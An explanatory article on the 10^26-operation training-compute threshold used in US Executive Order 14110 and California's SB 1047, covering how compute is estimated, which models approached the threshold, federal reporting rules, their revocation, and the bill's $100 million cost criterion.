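# The 10^26 FLOP threshold in US Executive Order 14110 and California's SB 1047

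## What 10^26 operations measures and where AI training stood in 2023

On October 30, 2023, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which instructed US government agencies on artificial intelligence. One provision required companies to report to the federal government on any AI model whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, a one followed by 26 zeros. In early 2024 Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in the California legislature. The version the legislature passed would have imposed safety duties on developers of models that exceeded the same threshold and cost more than $100 million to train. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, and President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

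Policy researchers use the term "compute threshold" for an amount of training compute above which a legal duty applies. Crossing the threshold triggered reporting under the order and would have triggered safety duties under the bill. Neither text capped training compute, so a company could have used ten times the threshold amount under either, provided that it filed the reports or met the duties. Public debate sometimes overlooked this. KSL's *When AI is powerful enough to be dangerous*, a reprint of a September 2024 Associated Press report, quotes the venture capitalist Ben Horowitz objecting to limits on "how much math you're allowed to do".

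### Operations and operations per second

The AI models at issue here are very large sets of numbers, called parameters, which a computer adjusts as it works through data. Each adjustment requires additions and multiplications. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) defines training compute as the total number of operations needed to train a model. Most of these are operations on floating-point numbers, which a computer stores in something like scientific notation, as a fixed number of digits and an exponent. One such operation is one FLOP. The threshold in *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) also counts integer operations, which use only whole numbers, so a developer could not have kept operations out of the count by switching to integer arithmetic.

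FLOP/s, by contrast, is the number of operations that a chip or cluster of chips can perform each second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article from The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, compares training compute to the distance a car has travelled, which makes FLOP/s the car's speed. Heim and Koessler work through an example with the Nvidia A100, a chip widely used for training at the time and rated at 312 trillion FLOP/s. One A100 running at that speed for a week performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations. A single chip would need roughly 10,000 years to reach 10^26, and a cluster of 25,000 would need 21 weeks. In practice the cluster would take longer, because real training runs never keep every chip at its rated speed.

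Part of the confusion may come from the order itself, which used both quantities a few lines apart. It applied the 10^26 test to models and a separate test to computing clusters with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second. A cluster running at exactly that speed would perform 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days.

Journalists confused total operations with operations per second from the start. CIO Dive, a trade publication, described the order's threshold in the week of the signing as 10^26 floating-point operations "per second". The Associated Press made the same mistake almost a year later, writing of 100 septillion calculations each second. That rate is a million times the order's threshold for computing clusters, and reaching it would take about 320 billion A100s. No developer has close to that much computing power, so a reader who trusted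 the AP report would have concluded that the rule applied to no one.

### Working out a model's training compute

For language models there is a rule of thumb that needs only two inputs:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is training compute, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data, counting repeats. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Processing a token takes two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working backwards through the network to find how each parameter should change takes about twice as many, which adds another four. The rule ignores some smaller terms.

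Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, is a convenient test of the rule because Meta published all three numbers. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives 405 billion parameters, 15.6 trillion tokens and 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP for pre-training, the long first run in which a model learns from broad data. The rule gives 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or about 3.79 × 10^25. Meta may well have used the same formula, in which case the match is weaker evidence that the rule is accurate. Pre-training used 38 percent of the compute needed to reach the American threshold. With the same number of parameters, Meta would have had to train on about 41 trillion tokens to reach it.

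A model with one trillion parameters reaches the threshold sooner, at roughly 16.7 trillion tokens (10^26 / (6 × 10^12)), which is only slightly more text than Meta used.

The rule is also accurate for much smaller models. For GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, it gives 3.15 × 10^23 operations, and *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists 3.14 × 10^23. The rule also matches a worked example in the European Commission's 2025 guidelines on the EU's AI law, in which a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens takes 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reproduces the example.

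In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only some of the parameters, so the total parameter count overstates the training compute. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on training data that tabulates the compute of a dozen or so open models, calls 6ND the "standard approximation" and counts only the active parameters for models of this type. A trillion-parameter model that uses 100 billion parameters per token, trained on the same 16.7 trillion tokens, comes to 10^25 operations, a tenth of the figure for an ordinary dense model, which uses all of its parameters for every token. Meta chose the dense design for Llama 3, so its full parameter count goes into the formula.

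If a developer has not published N and D, another way to estimate training compute is to multiply the number of chips by the length of the run and the speed the chips actually achieved. The Commission's guidelines also include an example of this method, for a model that used 370,000 hours of chip time on Nvidia H100s and 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. That is about 490 trillion operations per second for each chip, around half of the H100's rated speed for 16-bit arithmetic. Outsiders usually have to guess this fraction, and any error in the guess causes a proportional error in the estimate.

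It is also unclear which training counts toward the threshold. After pre-training, developers do post-training, which includes fine-tuning on narrower data and reinforcement learning. The order referred only to a model "trained using a quantity of computing power" above the threshold and did not name the stages. Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training, partly because fine-tuning then usually added only about 1 percent to the compute, and 14 percent in the largest case they knew of among models of this kind. They acknowledged that there was no standard method, but thought the details were not critical while the compute of the largest runs was growing about fourfold every year. That seems right for sorting models into broad classes, but the details would have mattered much more to a developer whose planned run came to 95 percent of the threshold.

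### Why regulators took compute as a sign of capability

The case for counting operations rests on scaling laws, the experimental finding that a model's loss (the error in its predictions) falls smoothly and predictably as developers increase training compute, along with parameters and data. Practical abilities tend to improve as loss falls, though much less smoothly. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* gives the example of the GPT-3 family, in which the smaller models could do almost no arithmetic until performance jumped at around 2 × 10^22 operations. Meta used scaling laws to pick a size for Llama 3 close to the best for its compute budget, and reported that the largest model beat the smaller ones as the laws predicted. Compute appeals to regulators because a developer chooses N and D before the run begins, and so can calculate the training compute before anyone can test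 the model for dangerous abilities. Heim and Koessler still called compute a very crude proxy for risk, fit for a first filter, and critics such as the computer scientist Sara Hooker thought even that assessment too generous.

### The models of 2023

When Biden signed the order, the most capable model available to the public was OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March. OpenAI had not disclosed how much compute it used to train the model. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of AI models, estimates 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, based on the likely number of chips and length of the training run, and labels the estimate low-precision. The threshold was a little under five times that estimate.

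The table compares Epoch's estimates for 2023 models and its figure for Llama 3.1 with figures from *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* for two older models.

| Model | Developer | Announced | Training compute (FLOP) | Share of 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | 2020 | 3.1 × 10^23 | 0.3% |
| PaLM | Google | 2022 | 2.5 × 10^24 | 2.5% |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 21% |
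| Inflection-2 | Inflection AI | November 2023 | 1.0 × 10^25 | 10% |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Google | December 2023 | 5.0 × 10^25 | 50% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 38% |

These figures differ in reliability. Inflection AI announced its own figure, and Llama's can be calculated from published details. For Gemini, Epoch combined what it knew about Google's hardware with an estimate inferred from benchmark scores. When Epoch tested the benchmark method on models whose compute it already knew, the results were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. If the Gemini figure were too low by that factor, Gemini 1.0 Ultra would be just over the threshold.

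In 2022 Epoch AI found that the compute used to train notable models had grown about fourfold a year since 2010, doubling every six months. It later widened the estimate to four to five times a year. At fourfold growth, training compute would reach 10^26 operations in spring 2024 if projected from GPT-4 (March 2023), or in mid-2024 if projected from Gemini (December 2023). When the executive order set the threshold in October 2023, the trend therefore implied that a model would cross it within a year. The first model above 10^26 in Epoch's data came slightly later, with xAI's Grok-3 in February 2025, according to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025).

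### The European Union's 10^25

The European Union set its threshold ten times lower, at 10^25 floating-point operations. Its AI Act, which the European Parliament and Council adopted in June 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than that. The developer must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. It can also argue that its model poses no such risk despite exceeding the threshold.

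The American threshold is ten times the European one, a gap equal to about twenty months of growth in training compute at the rates of the time. GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 Ultra, which people were already using, fall between the two. Heim and Koessler describe the American threshold as set above the frontier, aimed at models whose abilities nobody has yet seen, and the European one as set at the frontier, so that it also covers the best models of the day. In their view, a high threshold may miss a dangerous model, while a low one burdens developers whose models turn out to be harmless.

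The two laws also counted operations differently. The EU AI Act counts only floating-point operations, but its recitals add up the computation from pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning, so a model's total could be larger than under a count of pre-training alone.

### Who chose the number

The order gives no derivation of 10^26, and no official seems to have published one or claimed responsibility for the choice. The only explanations are two accounts from the days around the signing, one second-hand and one anonymous. *Why Biden's AI Executive Order Only Goes So Far* (Henshall, 2023) cites Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, who had attended a briefing before the order's release. Scharre recalled an official explaining that the threshold would exclude current models but would probably catch the next generation of leading ones. CIO Dive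 quoted an unnamed senior administration official saying much the same, but the official began with "My understanding is", which suggests that someone else worked out the figure.

The accounts agree on the aim and fit the estimates for 2023, but they do not explain why the threshold was set at 10^26 rather than, say, 6 × 10^25 or 3 × 10^26. The common reading is that officials chose the first power of ten above the existing models. This is an inference, but a fairly safe one, because 10^25 would have covered GPT-4, and 10^27 would have been nearly fifty times GPT-4's compute, or almost three years of growth at the rate of the time. Policy researchers have proposed both 10^26 and 10^27 as thresholds above the systems already in use, but nothing in the order's text links its number to their proposals.

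Wiener wrote that using 10^26 as the threshold in California avoided imposing safety-testing requirements on many models that, on the evidence at the time, could not cause critical harm. His reason concerned what existing models could do, whereas federal officials had spoken only of which models the threshold would cover. Both he and the White House treated the number as provisional. Under the order, 10^26 applied only until the Secretary of Commerce defined the technical conditions for reporting, which the Secretary was also to update regularly.

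## How the executive order's reporting threshold worked until its revocation

Section 4.2 of Executive Order 14110 set the provisional threshold. It gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days, until January 28, 2024, to require reports from developers of the most capable AI models and owners of very large computing clusters. The section did not itself oblige any company to report, so the threshold's effect depended on what the Commerce Department did with it.

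### Who had to report, and what

The reporting requirement applied to companies "developing or demonstrating an intent to develop" potential dual-use foundation models, the order's term for broadly capable models that could pose a serious risk to security or public safety. The text in the Federal Register required such a company to inform the government "on an ongoing basis" about its current and planned training activities and how it protected the training process from intruders and hackers. The company also had to disclose who owned and held the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and how it kept them secure. Someone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's permission.

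The company also had to report the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system fail or do harm. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a Commerce agency, had 270 days to write guidance for these tests. Until it did, companies had to report any tests they had run on whether the model could find and exploit software flaws, use software or tools to influence real or virtual events, replicate itself, or help non-state groups obtain biological weapons. Section 4.2 did not require companies to run any tests.

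Companies, individuals and other organizations that acquired, developed or possessed a potential large-scale computing cluster had to report its existence, location and total computing power.

### Compute as a stand-in for capability

The order defines a dual-use foundation model without mentioning training compute. The model must be trained on broad data, generally use self-supervision (learning from raw data without human labels), have at least tens of billions of parameters and work across a wide range of contexts. It must also perform well at tasks that pose a serious risk, or be easy to modify so that it does. The order's examples are helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model still meets the definition if it has safeguards that block users from the dangerous abilities.

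Most of that test can't be applied to a model that does not exist yet, and much of it is open to dispute even for a finished model. Section 4.2(b) therefore required the Secretary of Commerce to define "technical conditions" for reporting, in consultation with the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence. The order supplied default numbers, including the 10^26 threshold, that would apply "until such technical conditions are defined". This threshold could cover a harmless model and miss one that met every part of the definition but was trained with half as much compute.

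For models trained primarily on biological sequence data, such as DNA or proteins, the default was 10^23 operations, a thousandth of the general figure. Training GPT-3 in 2020 took about three times that much. The order gives no reason for the lower number, though an obvious one is that a model specialized in biology might become dangerous at a much smaller size than a general one. These models fit the order's definition of a dual-use foundation model poorly, since a model trained mostly on protein sequences has arguably not learned from "broad data" and may have far fewer than tens of billions of parameters. The default still applied to "any model" above the number.

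To meet the cluster test, machines had to sit in a single data center, be connected by a network carrying more than 100 gigabits per second, and have a combined theoretical maximum speed of 10^20 operations per second. The network speed matters because machines that train one model together must constantly exchange updates. Reaching 10^20 operations per second takes about 320,000 A100 chips at their rated speed, or roughly 100,000 of the newer H100s.

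A cluster exactly at the reporting limit could perform 10^26 operations, the general threshold for reporting a model, in 11.6 days at full speed, or in about 29 days at a more realistic 40 percent of full speed. The cluster threshold therefore identified sites that could train a reportable model in about a month. A cluster a third as large could do the same in about three months. Its owner would not have had to report the cluster, but the developer would still have had to report the model.

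Section 4.2(c) applied the same numbers to foreign customers of American cloud companies. It required Commerce to propose regulations making providers report the training run and the customer's identity whenever a foreign person used their services to train a large model that could help with malicious cyber activity. Foreign resellers would have had to give providers the same information. By default, a model counted only if it required more than 10^26 operations and was trained on a cluster that met the 10^20 test. A foreign customer could therefore have trained a model above 10^26 operations on a smaller cluster, over a longer period, without triggering a report.

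### The survey and the proposed rule

Commerce assigned its Bureau of Industry and Security, which also enforces export controls, to collect the reports. On January 26, 2024, two days before the deadline, the Bureau sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop potential dual-use foundation models. The department's October press release, *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI* (2024), stated that companies had notified the department of their red-team results, their plans to train powerful models and the large clusters they possessed.

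The survey happened once, but the order required continuing reports. On September 11, 2024, the Bureau published a proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024) that would have made reporting quarterly. A company would have had to email the Bureau if it was conducting a training run above 10^26 operations or acquiring a reportable cluster, or planned to do either within six months. The Bureau would then have sent detailed questions, which the company would have had 30 days to answer. After such a notification, a company with nothing further to report would have had to confirm this for seven consecutive quarters before it could stop. The rule would have applied to American companies, including their foreign branches, and to anyone located in the United States.

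The Bureau's proposal kept the 10^26 threshold and settled some of the counting questions the order had left open. The Bureau counted a multiply-accumulate, in which a chip multiplies two numbers and adds a third, as two operations, which matches the 6ND rule of thumb. If the Bureau had counted it as one, a developer could have trained with nearly twice as much compute before having to report.

The proposal also defined training as any process by which a model learns from data using computing power, and expressly included fine-tuning, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback. Heim and Koessler had recommended counting only pre-training. The proposal was less clear about whether to add the stages together, because the duty applied to a "training run" above the threshold. If a developer used 9 × 10^25 operations for pre-training and 2 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, the total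 of 1.1 × 10^26 would exceed the threshold, but neither stage would exceed it alone.

For clusters, the Bureau raised the network speed threshold from 100 to 300 gigabits per second and dropped the requirement that all the machines sit in one data center. It also specified that the 10^20 figure meant speed "without sparsity". Some chips can skip part of the arithmetic when enough of a model's parameters are zero, and manufacturers often advertise the resulting higher speed. Counting that speed would have extended the reporting requirement to clusters with about half as many chips. The Bureau left biological models to a separate survey.

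The Bureau estimated that between zero and 15 well-resourced technology companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters at the time. The zero reflects the Bureau's observation, citing Epoch AI, that 10^26 exceeded "all or virtually all models in use". It estimated the total paperwork at 5,000 hours a year, which for 15 companies is about 330 hours each, or two months of one employee's time. Omaar (2024) objected to using compute thresholds at all in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, a submission from the think tank Center for Data Innovation.

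### The dispute over the Defense Production Act

Congress had passed no law requiring AI developers to report to the government, so the order relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950. Presidents have mostly used that act, passed during the Korean War, to get factories to make things the country urgently needs. Critics of the order, many of them Republicans or free-market groups, argued that Biden was using an emergency supply law to regulate an industry. AI models were not in short supply, and the government was not trying to buy them. The critics said Congress could pass a law requiring AI companies to disclose safety tests if it wanted them to.

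The Bureau answered in the proposed rule by first citing the act, which authorizes the President to obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", including for studies of whether American industry can support the national defense. It also argued that defense manufacturers were already building AI into aircraft, satellites and cybersecurity software, and that the government needed to know how many companies were developing the most capable models in case it had to stimulate production. The Bureau wanted test results because an unreliable model in military equipment could injure or kill people, and security details because an adversary might disable or manipulate a model on which the military relied. Finally, information about dangerous capabilities would help the government decide whether to invest in defenses against them.

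This is a reasonable defense of the January survey, since the Bureau regularly surveys industries under the same authority. It is a weaker defense of quarterly reports with no end date, which look more like supervision than a study. The Bureau made its position harder to defend by saying that the order required companies to report "other information pertaining to the safety and reliability" of models, a category that does not appear in Section 4.2(a). When it announced the proposal, the Bureau also called the information vital for ensuring that AI technologies "meet stringent standards for safety and reliability", which is closer to what the critics described than to an industrial survey. However, the provision only required companies to report information, and gave Commerce no power to stop a training run or block a release. Trump revoked the order before any court had settled the question.

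### Revocation and the fate of the proposed rule

Trump revoked Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, as one of 78 executive actions listed in the Trump administration's *Executive Order 14148* (2025). Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, which deals only with AI. In that order, published in the Federal Register (2025), he directed White House officials to review everything that agencies had done under "the revoked Executive Order 14110". Agencies were then to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy of American dominance in AI.

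Order 14148 revoked Order 14110, though some papers wrongly credit Order 14179. The mistake is easy to make because the opening section of Order 14179 includes the words "this order revokes certain existing AI policies", but no later clause revokes Order 14110. In a March 2025 letter to the Speaker of the House, reproduced in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), Trump confirmed that he had revoked it through Order 14148.

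Commerce appears to have neither finalized nor formally withdrawn the proposed reporting rule. A proposed rule has no legal force, so the quarterly reporting duty never began. Commerce also never replaced the order's default technical conditions with its own, so the provisional 10^26 threshold lasted as long as the order did.

### Whether anything triggered the threshold

Commentators sometimes say the threshold was never triggered. Public evidence supports this if it means that no developer released a model trained with more than 10^26 operations while the order was in force. The first such model in Epoch AI's data, xAI's Grok-3, came out in February 2025, a few weeks after the revocation.

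The claim is probably wrong as a description of the reporting duty, though, because the duty covered companies that intended to develop such models, and it applied to planned training as well as finished models. xAI, for example, had certainly planned Grok-3 by January 20 and had almost certainly begun training it, since even a cluster at the order's reporting limit needs about 29 days to perform 10^26 operations at 40 percent of full speed. Other developers with models of that size on the way would have been in the same position.

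The order's wording is somewhat ambiguous because the default condition refers to a model that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations. Read literally, this would exclude models still in training, but then the duty to report plans would have applied to very little. The proposed rule removed the ambiguity by explicitly including planned runs.

Commerce's October 2024 press release is the best evidence that companies reported, but it does not show that anyone reported a plan above 10^26. It mentions only "powerful models", and the companies were answering a survey that the Bureau had chosen to send them. The Defense Production Act also bars the government from publishing the answers unless the President decides that withholding them would harm the national defense, so outsiders cannot check which plans, if any, exceeded the threshold.

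### The AI Diffusion Rule

The 10^26 threshold remained briefly in export law after the order was revoked. In its last days, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which took effect on January 13, 2025, with a compliance date of May 15 for most of its provisions. According to GAO, the congressional audit office, the rule required licenses to export advanced chips and the weights of the most advanced AI models. The control on weights used 10^26 operations as its threshold and applied only to closed-weight models, whose developers keep the weights private. A developer whose model exceeded the threshold would have needed permission to send the weights to many destinations, whereas Order 14110 had required only a report.

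Companies never had to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule. Commerce announced on May 13, two days before the compliance date, that it was rescinding the rule, according to *Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), a client note from the law firm Thompson Hine. *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*, from the law firm Akin Gump, adds that the head of the Bureau told its enforcement officials not to apply the rule.

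The formal paperwork took much longer. In February 2026 the Bureau sent the White House a final rule officially described as rescinding portions of the Diffusion Rule. *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (Chemical Facility Security News, 2026) reported that the Bureau withdrew the final rule in March.

### What replaced it

Federal policy now identifies the models of most concern by testing what they can do. Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026, two months after Anthropic announced that its model Mythos had exceptional hacking abilities. The Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026) directs agencies to develop a classified process for benchmarking AI models' cyber capabilities and to determine the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". It contains no compute threshold. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify,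 after consulting other officials. Developers may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.

Participation is formally voluntary, and the order disclaims any authority for mandatory licensing. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that coverage could have gaps if major developers decline to take part. Other observers doubt that developers can decline. *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, calls the arrangement mandatory licensing in practice, though it welcomes the shorter period, which was 90 days in an earlier draft.

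Later events give the doubters some support. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), an article from a liberal think tank, notes that ten days after the order, Commerce applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models and forced them off the public market. Later that month, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. The article describes the regulations in Biden's order as small by comparison. That is fair for section 4.2, whose reporting duty could not have delayed either release.

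The White House finished the details of the voluntary framework in August but did not publish them. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported, from sources briefed on the meetings, that the framework defines a covered model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. The framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". The Next Web reported that the coverage threshold is classified and that officials share it with developers only "as appropriate". In October, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) still listed which models the framework covers as a question without a public answer.

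A test of cyber capability measures the danger that worries officials much more directly than a count of operations does, and it resembles one of the examples in Biden's definition of a dual-use foundation model. But it can't be run until the model is developed enough to test. A developer could compare a planned training run with the 10^26 threshold by multiplying two numbers. Under Order 14409, a developer that wants to know whether its model is covered has to ask the government.

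## How SB 1047 combined 10^26 operations with a $100 million cost

Scott Wiener's bill took its 10^26 figure from Biden's order but attached much heavier duties to it, and the final version added a cost condition. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), which had cleared both houses by August 29, covered a model if training it took more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations and the computing cost more than $100 million. The developer had to reasonably assess that cost using average market prices for cloud computing at the start of training.

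A model had to exceed both thresholds to be covered. A model trained with 5 × 10^26 operations would not have been covered if the computing cost $90 million, nor would one trained with 9 × 10^25 operations at a computing cost of $300 million. Developers had to value the computing at average market prices at the start of training, even if they owned their chips or had negotiated a discount. Salaries and data did not count. A developer could therefore work out before training whether a model would be covered. But the bill did not specify which chips or what kind of rental contract the average should include, so two careful developers could have reached different figures for the same training run.

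Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft and misuse, build a way to shut it down completely, and publish a redacted safety protocol. Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties or $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The developer could not have released the model if the risk of such harm was unreasonable. The bill also would have required developers to get annual outside audits from 2026 and report safety incidents to the Attorney General within 72 hours.

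The cost calculation also determined the maximum fines. For a violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the Attorney General could seek up to 10 percent of the market cost of the training compute, and up to 30 percent for later violations. For a model that only just met the cost criterion, those limits come to $10 million and $30 million.

### How the cost criterion entered the bill

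The text that Wiener introduced on February 7, 2024 had no cost criterion. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations "in 2024", and also models below that number with similar performance or general capability (He, 2024, *As Congress stalls on AI regulation, sweeping California proposal would set benchmark*). According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis for an April 2 hearing, the second test then covered a model if its developer used enough compute that the model could reasonably be expected to match, on common benchmarks, one trained with more than 10^26 operations in 2024.

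The words "in 2024" appeared in both tests. In the compute test they were a drafting leftover that, read literally, would have limited coverage to models trained that year, and Wiener agreed to delete them. In the performance test they served to fix the standard at what 10^26 operations could achieve with 2024 methods. As algorithms improve, developers need less training compute to reach a given level of capability, so the compute needed for coverage would have fallen over time. For example, if a developer in 2027 could match that standard using only 3 × 10^25 operations, the performance test would still have covered the resulting model.

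A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce objected that nobody could tell what the definition meant in practice. It also argued that the thresholds would be obsolete within a year and that size was a poor guide to risk, because a small model could be more dangerous than a large one. The committee's staff agreed that the definition was unclear and asked who would decide which benchmarks counted. Because the duties began before training, developers would also have had to predict a model's scores before it existed.

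Critics also feared that the bill would reach smaller companies. They worried that many models would soon pass 10^26 and that the performance test would gradually catch smaller models too, according to MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal*. Wiener announced the cost criterion at a town hall, saying "We're not looking to cover startups", as Transformer reported in *Wiener: SB 1047 is 'not looking to cover startups'*. The June 5 version of *Senate Bill No. 1047* added the criterion and removed the performance test.

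The amendment made a training cost of over $100 million a legal condition for coverage, which seemed to change little at the time. In February, the law firm Akin Gump had already written in *California Introduces Senate Bill 1047* (2024) that models trained with 10^26 operations cost over $100 million to train, and *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, by the bill's supporters, used the same figure.

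Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who followed the bill closely, argued in *SB 1047 Is Weakened* that replacing "or" with "and" severely weakened the bill. He was right about the longer term. The old definition would have covered models trained with less and less compute as algorithms improved. The new one excluded any model below 10^26 operations, however capable, and models above that threshold would drop out as cheaper computing brought their cost below $100 million.

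### What 10^26 operations cost

Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, estimated the price of a 10^26 run in March 2024, before the bill had a cost criterion. Clark, in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, assumed that a developer would use Nvidia H100 chips with 8-bit arithmetic, run them at 40 percent of their rated speed of about 2 × 10^15 FLOP/s, and pay $2 per chip per hour. The calculation has three steps:

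- Operations per chip-hour: 2 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 3,600 = 2.88 × 10^18
- Chip-hours needed: 10^26 / (2.88 × 10^18) = 34.7 million
- Cost: 34.7 million × $2 = $69 million

Clark then added 50 percent for bugs, cluster problems and other mistakes, which brought the total to $104 million. Without that allowance, the estimate for a 10^26 run falls below the bill's $100 million threshold. The bill referred to the cost of the computing power used to train the model and did not mention failed runs. The most natural reading excludes runs that the developer abandoned, but it is less clear whether hours when the chips sat idle during a fault would count.

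Other reasonable assumptions also put the cost above $100 million. Clark estimated $119 million for the older A100, running at 60 percent of its rated speed and costing $0.80 an hour, before any allowance for failures. An H100 runs about half as fast with 16-bit arithmetic as with 8-bit, so switching to 16-bit would double the $69 million estimate to $139 million. Clark's $2 hourly price assumed a bulk discount, but the bill called for an average market price, which may well have been higher. With his other assumptions unchanged, a 10^26 run would cost $100 million at $2.88 an hour.

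### Why cheaper computing raised the threshold

At Clark's prices, one dollar buys 1.44 × 10^18 operations, so $100 million buys 1.44 × 10^26. A model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 operations would have passed the compute test and failed the cost test. The smallest covered model was therefore whichever of these was larger:

- 10^26 operations
- $100 million × the number of operations that a dollar buys

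At 10^18 operations per dollar, 10^26 operations cost $100 million. Once computing is cheaper than that, the cost criterion sets the real threshold, which rises in proportion to the number of operations a dollar buys.

| Assumptions | Cost of 10^26 operations | Operations for $100 million | Coverage begins above |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit, $2 an hour | $139 million | 0.72 × 10^26 | 10^26 |
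| A100, 16-bit, $0.80 an hour | $119 million | 0.84 × 10^26 | 10^26 |
| H100, 8-bit, $2 an hour | $69 million | 1.44 × 10^26 | 1.44 × 10^26 |
| Price-performance doubles from the H100 8-bit case | $35 million | 2.88 × 10^26 | 2.88 × 10^26 |
| Price-performance doubles again | $17 million | 5.76 × 10^26 | 5.76 × 10^26 |

The bill also adjusted the $100 million for inflation from 2026, which would have raised the threshold a little more. A chip shortage would have lowered the threshold, because $100 million buys less computing when chip rental prices rise, but never below 10^26 operations.

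One argument for letting the threshold rise is that Wiener wanted to spare startups, and a dollar figure reflects what a company can afford better than a count of operations does. The leading developers would probably have stayed covered, since the compute in their largest training runs was growing about fourfold a year, faster than prices could plausibly fall. The models no longer covered would have come from companies some way behind them.

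The cost threshold is a problem because a model does not become safer when it becomes cheaper to train. If anything, a lower price lets more people train one. Better algorithms make the problem worse. Suppose that price-performance and algorithmic efficiency both double from Clark's starting point. A developer could then spend just under $100 million on 2.88 × 10^26 operations and get a model about as capable as one trained with 5.76 × 10^26 operations using 2024 methods. The bill would not have covered this model, although the performance test that Wiener removed would have covered a model equivalent to about a sixth of those 5.76 × 10^26 operations.

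### What the state agency could change

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection foresaw part of this problem in *SB 1047 (Wiener)*, its analysis of June 18, 2024. It noted that the Legislature might have to change the cost criterion if 10^26 models came to cost less than $100 million and also proved dangerous. The committee proposed letting a new Frontier Model Division update the compute figures from 2027, but not the dollar figure. Its staff thought that better data and model design might one day make a 10^25 model dangerous, or that 10^26 models might prove harmless and overseeing them would waste the regulator's time.

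Amendments in August dropped the planned division and gave the job to the existing Government Operations Agency. The enrolled bill required the agency to issue regulations updating the compute thresholds for new and fine-tuned models by January 1, 2027, and every year after that. The agency had to consider the compute used for models identified as likely to cause critical harm, similar federal thresholds, and comments from interested groups. A nine-member Board of Frontier Models had to approve the regulations. If the agency missed the deadline, the original thresholds stayed in force until it acted. *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* confirms that the agency could not change the monetary thresholds.

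At Clark's prices, this meant the agency could have narrowed the bill's coverage but not widened it. Raising the compute threshold to 10^27 would have exempted many models. If the agency had instead lowered it to 10^25 in response to the danger the committee described, coverage would still have begun at 1.44 × 10^26, because a 10^25 run cost only about $7 million and would not have met the cost criterion. Only the Legislature could have extended coverage to those smaller models.

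### Fine-tuned models

A company can take someone else's trained model and train it further, so the bill had to specify when that company became responsible for the result. The June 5 version set the threshold at 25 percent of the compute used to train the original model. The Assembly committee replaced this with a fixed 3 × 10^25 operations, which a company could apply without knowing how much compute the original developer had used.

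In August Wiener also added a cost condition for fine-tuned models. Calvin, writing for one of the bill's sponsors in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, explained that anyone who spent less than $10 million on fine-tuning would have no duties as a developer, and that no agency could change that figure. In the final bill, fine-tuning a covered model produced a new covered model only if it took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. At Clark's prices, 3 × 10^25 operations cost about $21 million, so the compute threshold would have decided most cases at first. If price-performance had slightly more than doubled, the cost threshold would have decided most cases instead.

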